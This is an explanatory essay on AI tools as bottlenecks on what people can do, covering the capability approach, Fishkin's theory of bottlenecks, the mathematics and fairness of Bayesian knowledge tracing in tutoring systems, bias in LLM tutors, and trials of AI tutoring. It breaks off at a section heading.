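# AI tools as bottlenecks: how tutoring systems, recommender systems and social media shape what people can do and be

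## What does it mean to call an AI tool a bottleneck on what people can do and be?

People now use software that adapts to them to reach much of what they once reached directly or through a teacher, a librarian or a newspaper editor. An intelligent tutoring system estimates what a learner knows and picks the next exercise. A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to videos, posts or job advertisements and ranks them accordingly. AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer a question directly where a search engine would list sources, and social media platforms determine who sees whose messages. Philosophers of technology say that such software *mediates*, meaning that it stands between a person and the world and shapes what the person can see, do or reach.

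Companies usually judge AI tools by how many people use them and for how long, and education researchers judge them by test scores. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose judging them by what they leave people really able to do and be. They write that AI tools "function as bottlenecks for our functionings". "Functionings" is a term from the capability approach, a theory of well-being. "Bottleneck" has a precise meaning in the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of equal opportunity, but Ratti and Graves do not draw on that theory, and the two theories fit together less neatly than the phrase suggests.

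### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began the capability approach in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later gave it its other main version. Sen objected to two common ways of judging how well off people are, by what they have and by how satisfied they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) retells an example from Sen's 1979 lectures "Equality of What?", in which two people have the same resources but one has a disability. If she uses a wheelchair, she must pay for it and can go only where it can go, so equal resources leave her worse off in two ways. Equalising satisfaction does not solve this, because if she is easy to please and the other person is not, more money goes to the person without the disability. Sen also found that people who live in deprivation tend to lower their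 expectations, so they can be content despite what they lack. A satisfaction survey about a news feed has the same problem, since a user may like the feed partly because she does not know what it leaves out.

Sen proposed looking instead at what people manage to do and be. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as reading, being well nourished or having friends. A *capability* is a functioning, or a set of them, that a person could really achieve and is free to choose. Someone who fasts and someone who starves have the same functioning with respect to food, since neither eats, but the person who fasts could eat. Similarly, enrolment figures don't distinguish a pupil who decides against a physics course from one whose school offers none.

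A capability is a practical freedom. A citizen with a legal right to vote lacks the capability to do so if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. Some capabilities also depend on what other people do. Nobody can have a friendship or hold an assembly alone, so several scholars speak of collective capabilities. This matters for any tool whose value depends on who else uses it.

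Nussbaum, unlike Sen, fixed a list of the capabilities that count, and Ratti and Graves follow her. Her ten central capabilities include bodily health, "senses, imagination and thought" (which education serves) and "affiliation" (living with and caring about others). She holds that a government owes every citizen a threshold level of each. The list is a way to tell which gains in capability are worth having. Ratti and Graves point out that being able to become a hitman is also a capability, and no society would want to expand it.

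*Conversion factors* are the conditions that determine how much functioning a person gets out of a resource. The standard example is a bicycle. How much mobility it gives its owner depends on whether they are physically able to ride and have learned how (personal conversion factors), whether local custom lets women cycle (a social one), and whether there are decent roads (an environmental one). Ratti and Graves borrow a comparison from the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken, in which a bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands, with its cycling infrastructure, but may add nothing in a desert.

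Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, adds digital conversion factors, such as access to computers, a phone network and broadband. A separate label is useful for software because a missing connection cuts off every online tool at once, although the Stanford Encyclopedia already counts the means of communication among environmental factors. *CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing reproductive-health technologies, adds "sociotechnical" conversion factors, the ways a tool's own design affects what users can do with it. These factors explain how two people with the same phone and app can end up with different capabilities. Software is therefore both a resource and a conversion factor, whereas the bicycle is only a resource. A school's learning platform, for example, is a resource that pupils convert into learning, and it also affects how much they get out of the school.

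Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested how conversion factors affect the use of AI assistants. For *HearsayBench*, they wrote 400 requests for help, set in more than 80 regions, from people whose circumstances block the obvious solutions, such as refugees without papers, migrant workers tied to an employer and people hours from a clinic. The requests never mention the obstacle outright, because people seldom explain what they live with every day. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa is useless to her. The researchers ran 15 models and had one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, grade every answer from 1 to 5, including its own. On a subset that annotators from the regions also graded, its scores agreed closely with theirs. Every model scored higher on understanding the person's situation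 than on giving advice the person could act on, and the second score was on average 24 per cent lower. For the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the drop was only 5 per cent (4.41 to 4.17), so the gap is closing. No model averaged above 3.1 out of 5 on safety, meaning whether following its advice would expose the user to harm. The study graded advice and did not follow real users, but its results suggest that two people with equal access to an assistant can get unequal use out of it because of their circumstances rather than their devices.

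### The argument of Ratti and Graves

Ratti and Graves build their claim on an older idea, *algocracy*. The sociologist A. Aneesh used the word in studies of migrant labour for a way of organising work in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do, as prices do in a market and rules and regulations do in a bureaucracy. The philosopher John Danaher took the term into political philosophy in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure how the people in the system deal with one another, with the data and with the community outside. He uses the word neutrally, but worries specifically about public decisions, such as tax enforcement or sentencing, that rest on computations no citizen can follow.

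From there the reasoning of Ratti and Graves runs roughly as follows.

1. Any technology can change capabilities. It can expand them directly, as the bicycle does. It can reshape institutions, as telemedicine changes the relation between patient and doctor. It can even alter what people take a capability to be, as social media have altered ideas about personal relationships.
2. AI tools in particular structure how people interact with each other and which opportunities they find within a given setting. This is the point about algocracy.
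3. What people can achieve, and what they think of trying to achieve, depends on that structure. AI tools therefore shape capabilities.
4. Capabilities concern the kind of life a person values, and ethics is about how to live. Whatever shapes capabilities is therefore ethically relevant by definition.
5. So AI tools are ethically relevant just by operating, even when they do nothing that anyone would call moral or immoral.

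The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is also the step a sceptic would challenge. If shaping capabilities is enough for ethical relevance, then a railway timetable is ethically relevant too. Ratti and Graves can accept this, since their first step covers every technology. On their account, AI differs in its scale and in how it slowly becomes invisible to the people who use it. Ratti later writes only that both *seem* unprecedented, and the argument can't go much further without evidence on how many people rely on a given tool and whether they notice what it does.

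The conclusion that a tutoring program matters ethically also leaves open whether the program is good for anyone. To judge that, Ratti and Graves would ask which conversion factors the designers assumed their users have. They develop this question into a procedure for auditing AI tools.

Applying Danaher's account of governance systems to everyday applications also requires some care. A taxpayer cannot opt out of the tax office's software, whereas a viewer can close a video app and a student can often open a book. Algorithms may structure both situations, but they don't constrain the viewer as they do the taxpayer.

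Ratti and Graves briefly give three examples of bottlenecks for functionings, without figures for any of them. They write that intelligent tutoring systems and similar applications drastically affect education, especially remote learning, and so affect the capability of senses, imagination and thought. Their second example is that technology can give learners educational content they couldn't otherwise get where they live. Their third is that social media shape meaningful relations with other people, which affects the capability of affiliation.

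Ratti and Graves discuss an algorithm widely used in American health care to estimate patients' health risks. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it scored Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used past spending on health care as a stand-in for need. Spending reflects need fairly well among people who can get care, but access to care depends on insurance, a steady income and a nearby clinic. The designers had in effect assumed that everyone had these conversion factors, so the algorithm underestimated the needs of patients who lacked them. Ratti and Graves also imagine a tool that selects diabetes patients for home-delivered meals, where a designer might wrongly assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave.

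The Obermeyer case is solid evidence that a tool can restrict a capability through the conversion factors its makers overlook. But it is evidence about only one kind of tool, which ranks people for a scarce service without their taking part. A student works with a tutoring system for months, and what she gets out of it depends on her own effort as well as on the software. Ratti and Graves illustrate their claim about education and social life but do not try to test it.

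### Fishkin's bottlenecks

Fishkin's theory starts from the premise that literal equality of opportunity is impossible, because parents differ, "merit" always contains past advantage, and people want different things. In Brookings' *Bottlenecks*, a short commentary on his book of the same name, he proposes looking instead for the "narrow places through which people must pass" to reach a wide range of opportunities. A college degree can be one, and so can having enough money. He asks readers to imagine a perfectly fair test, taken at eighteen, that permanently decides who gets all the desirable jobs in a society. Opportunities are equal, but something is still wrong because so much depends on a single test.

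*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to algorithms, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams that Fishkin also discusses. A society has two roles, warrior and non-warrior, and warriors get all the good food, housing, pay and esteem. At sixteen everyone enters a contest of strength, bravery and tactics, and an algorithm picks the winners. Even if the algorithm considers only fighting ability, warriors' children have an edge because their parents feed them better and train them. Suppose the society removes that edge by raising all children from birth in identical warrior academies. A gifted scribe or potter now has the same training as everyone else but still has no way to live well. The remaining problem is how opportunities are structured, since the only route to a good life is a contest that rewards one sort of talent.

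A bottleneck can be described by its severity and its legitimacy. *Severity* is how much it constrains opportunity, which depends on its pervasiveness and strictness. *Pervasiveness* is the range of people and opportunities it affects. *Strictness* is how firmly it excludes people who don't pass, from a weak preference through a strong one to an absolute requirement. The warriors' algorithm has the maximum of both, since it controls everyone's access to everything of value and nobody gets access without being selected. *Legitimacy* is how justifiable the bottleneck's allocation of opportunities is. Jain and colleagues split it into mathematical legitimacy, which is accuracy at the task as the designers framed it, and social legitimacy, which is whether that framing was reasonable for the opportunity at stake. The health-risk algorithm was well calibrated as a forecast of spending, but spending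 was the wrong thing to forecast.

Jain and colleagues follow Fishkin in treating severity as more urgent than legitimacy. An illegitimate bottleneck always calls for repair, but a severe one does so even when its criteria are legitimate, as with the perfectly fair test at eighteen. Severity is also harder to assess, because it depends on what other routes exist, whereas an auditor can often check an algorithm's legitimacy by examining that algorithm alone.

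Their main worry about severity is *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar software. They report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service, so one quirk in the software could shut the same applicant out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that this raises the number of people excluded. Take three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. If the firms share an algorithm, it could produce any of six rankings, and C ends up jobless in the two that place C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C ends up jobless in 12. The chance is one in three either way, and with two jobs for three people, one person always goes without.

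This reply works well for hiring, but it assumes a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if firms hired everyone above some score, separate algorithms would leave fewer people without a job, but they answer that this just assumes more jobs. Learning, being informed and having friends are closer to the case they set aside, since one pupil learning fractions doesn't stop another from learning them. If every school uses the same tutoring program and it misjudges one pupil in ten, those pupils have no better program to turn to. If pupils could try two programs that each misjudged one in ten independently, only one in a hundred would be misjudged by both. Real programs would probably share some mistakes, so the gain from variety would be smaller. Still, the worry about severity is stronger for tools that teach and inform than for tools that allocate jobs.

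Fishkin distinguishes several kinds of bottleneck, and one of them, the developmental bottleneck, applies directly to education. Brookings' *Bottleneck 1*, a companion piece on early childhood, quotes his definition of developmental bottlenecks as opportunities that people must pass through to develop abilities they will need on many of the paths their society offers. Learning to read is one example. The other kinds involve qualifications, such as a diploma that employers require, and instrumental goods, such as money.

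A society can loosen a bottleneck by helping people through it or around it. Fishkin's example, in Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism*, is a country where good jobs require English. The country can help people through the bottleneck by teaching more of them English, or around it by reorganising workplaces so that fewer jobs require English.

### Three ways in which a tool can mediate

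One of Ratti and Graves's examples seems to fit this theory poorly. Online material that reaches a learner cut off by geography is a route around the bottleneck of distance. They seem to use the word more loosely, for a tool that shapes what reaches a person through it. Even a tool that gives people new opportunities can do that. In Fishkin's sense, a tool becomes a bottleneck only when people must go through it to reach what lies beyond, and this can change over time. An online course that supplements a village school is an extra path. If the authorities then close the school because the course exists, the course becomes the only path, even though the course itself hasn't changed.

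Mediation also covers different things. The simplest is *access*, where a tool lets people in or keeps them out. Sometimes the tool makes a decision about a person, as when software screens an application. Sometimes the digital conversion factors prevent a person from using the tool, because they lack a device or connection, cannot pay the fee, or do not know the right language.

A tool can also mediate by *selection*, choosing what people see once they have access. Ratti and Graves mention this briefly when they write that AI tools make some things visible while obscuring others, and so affect people's sense of what is available for them to achieve. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a fuller account, contrasting passive conduits, which only carry messages, with algorithmic intermediaries, which monitor the relations they carry and adjust them in real time. Selection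 usually constrains people less than denying them access, because they can still find the hidden items if they look. How much it constrains them depends on their alternatives. Ratti gives the example of a recommender system that cuts users off from other viewpoints. He stresses that filtering alone does not do this, and that it happens where users get little news or educational content from elsewhere.

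Finally, tools build or weaken what people can do on their own. Fishkin's developmental bottlenecks belong here. In the terms of the capability approach, the tool changes a personal conversion factor. A program that teaches a child to read gives her an ability she can use with any book. A program that reads everything aloud lets her hear a story but may leave her no better able to read the next one, although it may be the best option available for a blind child.

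A single tool can do all of this at once, expanding what a person can do in some ways and limiting it in others. A pupil in a remote village who gets an AI tutor over a new broadband line can study a subject her school never taught, but the tutor chooses which parts of it she sees and in what order. Even with broadband and good lessons, she may not be able to solve the problems without the tutor.

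## How does a tutoring system decide what a student may learn next?

An intelligent tutoring system divides a subject into small skills, such as adding fractions with different denominators. After the student answers each task, the system updates its estimate of the probability that she has mastered the skill. While the estimate stays below a threshold, she gets more tasks on the same skill, sometimes with hints. Once it passes the threshold, she moves on to the next skill. Educators call this mastery learning.

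The threshold works as a gate, and where later skills build on earlier ones it can be a developmental bottleneck in Fishkin's sense. Some programs enforce it more strictly than others. MATHia, Carnegie Learning's program for American middle and high schools, gives a student practice in a unit until the estimate is high enough for every skill in that unit. It has more than 600,000 users a year, according to *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024). Rori is a mathematics tutor that more than 63,000 people in seven African countries have used over WhatsApp. It also estimates mastery but lets users change topic or grade level whenever they like, according to *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025).

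Designers also choose what counts as evidence of mastery. MATHia counts an answer as correct only if the student gets it right on the first attempt without a hint (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*). A student who asks for a hint out of caution therefore gets the same mark as one who answers wrongly.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

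Both programs estimate mastery with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the early 1990s. An early paper, *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describes a program that helped students write short pieces of code. For each of several hundred programming rules, the program estimated the probability that the student knew it, and updated the estimate whenever the student had a chance to apply the rule. Researchers have since built neural networks that predict a student's next answer better. But Zambrano and colleagues describe the older method as the most used in practice and about as good at estimating when a student has reached mastery.

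The method needs four numbers for each skill. The prior is the probability that a student already has the skill before the first task. The learning rate, T, is the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it in the course of one task. The slip rate, S, is the probability that a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway, and the guess rate, G, is the probability that a student who lacks it answers correctly. Write L for the current estimate, which starts at the prior. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

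K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The numerator is the probability that the student has the skill and answers correctly, and the denominator adds the probability that she lacks it and guesses. After a wrong answer the formula becomes

K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

In either case she may have learned something from the task itself, so the new estimate is

L′ = K + (1 − K)T

This example uses a prior of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.95. A correct first answer gives K = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the chance of learning raises this to 0.69. The table follows two students, one of whom makes a single mistake.

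| After task | All answers correct | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.98, moves on | 0.69 |
| 4 | | 0.92 |
| 5 | | 0.98, moves on |

The mistake wipes out the gain from the first answer. With these numbers, an error is eight times as likely from a student who lacks the skill as from one who has it (0.8 against 0.1), while a correct answer is only four and a half times as likely from a student who has the skill as from one who lacks it (0.9 against 0.2). The second student therefore needs five tasks instead of three. The formula treats a typo and a misunderstanding alike, so if her mistake was a typo, the two extra tasks were unnecessary.

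Developers choose the threshold, usually 0.95, though some have used 0.8 or 0.9. A higher threshold takes more of students' time, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which unneeded practice made up as much as 58 per cent of all practice. To see whether a higher threshold might help, they compared the estimates for 543 Rori users at the end of one lesson with their results in the next. Students who finished at 0.98 or above got 83 per cent of the next lesson's questions right, against 69 per cent for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrank to about four points once the analysis allowed for differences between students and between problems. Rori did not hold students back, so even those four points may partly reflect which students were already doing well.

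### A gate set for the average student

Developers estimate the four numbers from past students' answers and usually apply the same numbers to everyone. In the worked example, three correct answers in a row raise the estimate above 0.95, however low it had fallen. The gate is therefore close to a rule requiring three correct answers in a row, which makes its mistakes easy to calculate.

A student who lacks the skill, and doesn't learn it along the way, has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing the first three tasks by luck if her guess rate is 0.2. If the questions are multiple choice and some options are easy to rule out, the real guess rate may be 0.4, which raises her chance to 6.4 per cent. A student who has the skill but slips one time in ten gets three in a row right 73 per cent of the time. If he slips three times in ten, perhaps because he reads the language of the questions slowly or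 types on a cracked phone, he does so only 34 per cent of the time. Under a strict three-in-a-row rule, he would then need 6.4 tasks on average, compared with 3.7 if he slipped one time in ten, and the extra tasks would teach him no new mathematics.

Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who introduced the method, reported a related problem in 1994: their model gave above-average students more practice than they needed and below-average students less. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) measured how large this effect could be by simulating slow learners (learning rate 0.05) and fast learners (0.3). They fitted one model to a mixture of the two, which gave a learning rate of about 0.1, and used it to decide when each student had finished. The model moved 5.5 per cent of slow learners on before they had the skill, compared with 0.3 per cent of fast learners. A rule that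 moved students on after three correct answers in a row did worse, at 10.3 and 0.9 per cent.

Those gaps are small compared with what happens without any adaptation. A teacher who set everyone the same number of tasks would have to give students about 46 unneeded tasks each to get the same gap. But Doroudi and Brunskill simulated only one skill, and shortfalls can add up over a course in which each skill depends on the last. Knowledge tracing also treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks. In the pair's simulation of students who improved gradually instead, the system let slow learners move on when they could answer 45 per cent of questions correctly and fast learners at 56 per cent, even though each group had its own fitted model.

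Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used the same slow and fast learners to examine what happens when the data come only from the fast ones, as they might if a company piloted its program in selective schools. Slow learners had then learned 61 to 64 per cent of the skills when they moved on, depending on the length of the course, and fast learners had learned 96 to 98 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.998 brought the slow learners up to 95 per cent in a course of 20 skills, but fast learners then had to do 175 tasks instead of 121.

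Their remedy starts with both possibilities open and adjusts the weight it gives each as the student answers. Over 20 skills, it taught both groups about 97 per cent of the material, using almost exactly as many tasks as each group's own model would have set. It needed no information about who the students were, but it needed answers from more than one skill, because a single skill gives too few to tell a slow learner from an unlucky one.

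In the same paper, Tschiatschek and colleagues show that a tutor can predict two groups' answers equally well and still teach one group much less. Auditors often measure how well a model predicts each group's answers by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The researchers constructed a model with an AUC of 0.67 for both of two simulated groups. It stopped everyone after about three tasks per skill, by which time one group had learned 75 per cent of the skills and the other, which needed about fifteen tasks per skill, had learned 29 per cent. Because they chose the model to make this point, the example is little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

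### What data from real students show

All of these findings come from simulated learners. Zambrano and colleagues tested knowledge tracing on 5,856 real MATHia students in a school district in the north-eastern United States, more than 4,000 of them economically disadvantaged. It predicted answers about equally well for every demographic group and for combinations of groups. This is encouraging, but Tschiatschek and colleagues found that equal prediction is not sufficient. Carnegie Learning has also adjusted MATHia's tasks over many years to fit the method, so other programs may do worse.

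Stinar and colleagues looked instead at reading ability, using two years of MATHia data from 8,549 students. They used an existing model to predict reading ability from students' first few interactions with the program, and compared the weakest quarter with the rest. Knowledge tracing was again unbiased on average but biased on particular skills. Mastery rates after the first answer were 0.69 for weaker readers and 0.78 for the rest. Reading ability is a personal conversion factor here. A pupil who can add fractions but stumbles over the wording of the problem has a high slip rate, so a gate meant to test her mathematics partly tests her English.

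The neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained four of them on 15.9 million answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform whose data record which pupils qualify for free school meals or related support. All four predicted poorer pupils' answers less well, by about two points of AUC, and the most accurate network had the largest gap. The gap varied widely by skill and was more than five times the overall figure on the worst one. The researchers tried two standard corrections, one that gives some students' answers more weight in training and one that trains the network to hide a student's group. Neither narrowed the gap without ruining the predictions. The researchers call the gaps small in absolute terms and don't claim that any pupil learned less because of them.

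The second kind of correction can also harm students who are behind. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, point out that a tutor uses its predictions to decide whether to help, which exercise comes next and when a skill counts as mastered. Suppose one group really is behind and a developer removes the difference from the predictions. The model then overestimates the students who are behind, so they get less help and harder exercises, and their practice stops too early.

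The paper also shows that if the corrected predictions may use only the student's record, squared prediction error must increase by at least p₀p₁Δ²/R². Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap the best model predicts between them, and R² measures how well the record reveals which group a student belongs to. With two equal groups, a gap of 0.1 and an R² of 0.1, the minimum increase is 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.025. Hounzinhin and colleagues measured an average increase of 0.021 in a knowledge-tracing network. This seems small, but the error shifts each group's predictions in one direction. They argue that fairness should be addressed when deciding who gets help. In their simulated tutor, simply giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as a more elaborate controller.

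### When the tutor is a language model

AI tutors built on large language models usually have neither a list of skills nor a threshold. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of such tutors. Only 20 of the tutors explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 used that estimate to choose what to do next. An explicit teaching policy, such as asking guiding questions, was present in 62. Some developers connect a language model to Bayesian knowledge tracing, but this is still uncommon.

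Most AI tutors control when a student may move on through a prompt, the written instructions that the developer gives the model. In a typical prompt, the developer states the student's school year and tells the model to offer hints and questions but not the final answer. The student gets past a problem when the model accepts her answer, or when it gives the answer away despite the instruction. How strictly the model withholds answers depends on its training. Adak and colleagues describe experiments in which rewarding a tutor for getting problems solved quickly made it reveal more solutions, while rewarding stricter teaching meant that students finished fewer problems in the short run. Finding out whether withholding answers helps students learn more requires trials with real students.

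The level of the lesson depends on the model's guess. A developer can ask for explanations suited to a beginner, but Adak and colleagues cite a study in which tutors drifted from the requested level as the conversation went on, and another in which models barely adjusted their teaching to information about the student's errors. A student can get around this kind of gate more easily than a threshold, by asking to skip ahead or opening another chatbot that will simply answer. But it is harder to inspect, because there is no score to show why she got an easier explanation than her neighbour.

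### Different material for different students

Several research groups have tested whether the system's guess depends on who the student seems to be. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks in education, reports an early result on marking, in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same essay a lower score when the prompt described the pupil as coming from a low-income background.

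In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to explain mathematics and science problems to 200 invented students, 100 Indian and 100 American. They measured the explanations with readability formulas that estimate the years of schooling a text requires. All four models wrote simpler explanations for students described as poor. With GPT-4o mini, the difference was about 0.4 of a school grade for Indian profiles and 0.6 for American ones. Most models also wrote simpler text for rural students, students taught in Hindi or a regional language, and disabled students, although one model did the reverse for disabled students. Caste and race mostly made no significant difference. The gap between the most privileged and most disadvantaged combinations of traits reached 2.55 grades.

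Readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences, so a lower grade level can mean plainer prose with the same content. But one pair of answers suggests that the content differed too. Given the same circuit problem, a model began its explanation for a wealthy city student with the calculation, and its explanation for a poor, disabled, rural student with what a lamp and a capacitor do. Both answers had the same length limit, so explaining the basics left less room for the harder steps. Some students would welcome the slower start, but neither profile included any information about what the student could do, and both students were already in college.

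*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) examined teaching behaviour rather than reading level. Five AI tutors coached a simulated student through mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, and the researchers varied only how the student was described to the tutor. Another model, checked against human raters, scored every turn on behaviours such as spotting the mistake or splitting the problem into steps. Cues about first language and immigration changed the tutoring most, especially in physics, while cues about gender and income changed it less. In some cases a name alone changed the tutoring. Llama 3.1 8B varied its tutoring the least when students were described explicitly, but it was among the most sensitive to names.

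This seems to conflict with the income effect that Gupta and colleagues found in every model, but the two studies measured different things, and a tutor can ask the same guiding questions in simpler words. The scores in *EduFair-Bench* are also average absolute differences. They show how much the tutoring changed but not which group got the better lesson, and they include some chance variation, so the smaller figures mean little. The language effects are harder to dismiss. The two strongest were two to nearly three times the researchers' cut-off for a meaningful difference.

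Neither study involved real students, and both used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer tutors may behave differently. Better models won't necessarily be fairer. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' test of practical advice, the strongest model had a small gap, but Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern among their five tutors. Leaving the description of the student out of the prompt may not be enough either. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of AI writing feedback, cites research finding that language models can infer things about students from their essays.

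A tutoring system can reasonably use background information about a student. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend that a tutor start from whatever its designers can learn about her and then correct itself from her answers. An AI tutor that doesn't estimate what she knows can't reliably make those corrections.

### Placement tests and overruling the system

A placement test controls entry to a whole course. Many colleges, particularly in the United States, have given new students a short computer-based test to decide who starts in college-level mathematics and who must first take a remedial course that earns no credit towards a degree. Slips and guesses affect these results too. If the pass mark is 14 out of 20, a student who would get 75 per cent of such questions right in the long run still fails about one time in five. That bad luck can add a term of study and its fees, whereas a slip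 in the worked example added two tasks.

Errors in a placement test are also hard to find. A college that wrongly sends a student to the remedial course never finds out how she would have done in the harder one, whereas a tutoring system gets another answer a minute later and can revise its estimate. Allowing retakes or counting school grades too makes the test a less strict bottleneck. Without either, it resembles a smaller version of Fishkin's single test at eighteen. The EU's AI Act classifies software that makes such assignments as high-risk.

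Within a course, a teacher may be able to override the system. Teachers who use Carnegie Learning's software can move a student out of a unit before she has mastered it, and the program moves her on anyway once she reaches a maximum number of problems. Both options help students whom the system has wrongly held back, but they can also do harm. For example, a teacher who moves a whole class ahead to keep it together moves slow learners on before they are ready, as a badly fitted model does.

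Dang and colleagues recommend that people review mastery decisions for the skills and groups where an audit has found a problem. Knowledge tracing gives reviewers a probability to check for each skill, and Zhang and colleagues say programs still rely on the method partly because these probabilities are useful to teachers. In 68 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, the AI tutor made no explicit estimate of the student's mastery. A teacher who doubts such a tutor's decision has to work from the prompt and the transcripts, and a student who uses the tutor alone at home has no teacher to question its decisions.

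## Do students learn more with an AI tutor, and which students?

Students usually get more problems right while using an AI tutor. This is weak evidence of learning, because the tutor may have done part of the work. Researchers therefore also test students without the tutor, immediately afterwards or some days later, and compare them with students who never had it. These unaided tests measure what students can carry over to the next problem when they no longer have access to the tutor, which the capability approach would count as a personal conversion factor.

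Most researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), which puts results from different tests on one scale. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Gains of that size are uncommon. The median effect across randomised trials of school programmes is 0.10 SD, according to a figure cited in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026).

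### Testing students without the tool

In a well-known 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where no one could use it (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*). A third group used a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld solutions. These students largely avoided the loss but learned no more than students without AI (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*).

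Later trials have found gains that last after students stop using the tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose some computer rooms where students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and banned AI in the others. Everyone then took a test without aids, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead.

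The first test had only five multiple-choice questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. Graders also rated essays by students allowed AI 0.34 SD higher, and a week later, when nobody had AI, the same students' new essays were still 0.24 SD better. These are *intention-to-treat* effects, meaning averages over everyone offered AI, including the roughly 30 per cent who didn't use it.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team ran with the mathematics platform Eedi, involving 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's teaching model, LearnLM, drafted messages that a human tutor checked. They then tried the same question again. After LearnLM's help 93 per cent got it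 right, compared with 91 per cent after a human tutor's help and 65 per cent after a hint, but the gain shrank once the help stopped.

Pupils then answered the first question of the next unit without help. Of those tutored by LearnLM, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 61 per cent of those with human tutors and 56 per cent of those given hints. LearnLM's lead over hints had fallen from 28 points to 10. Its lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference between them. The trial doesn't show what pupils would learn from LearnLM alone, because human tutors checked its messages. They approved 76 per cent with at most two characters changed and edited or rewrote the rest. Their most common reason was pacing, because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a pupil had run out of patience.

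*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without a supervising tutor. It recruited 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, to practise for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a new test unaided. The AI tutors ranged from small open models to GPT-5.5 Pro. Participants who used an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or up to two extra correct answers out of 27.

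Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Northcutt and colleagues call this equivalent because the whole interval lies within a margin of 4.09 points either way. That margin is wide compared with a total gain of 6.15 points, but even at the unfavourable end of the interval, AI tutoring would keep about two-thirds of the benefit. Taken separately, the mathematics half of the test also showed equivalence, but the verbal half did not. The cheapest AI tutor cost under seven cents a session, compared with a market rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

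These participants took the test right after the session, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later. The researchers also excluded people who didn't finish, made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. This was reasonable for comparing tutors, but the finding applies only to students who work for an hour.

### Losses in ordinary coursework

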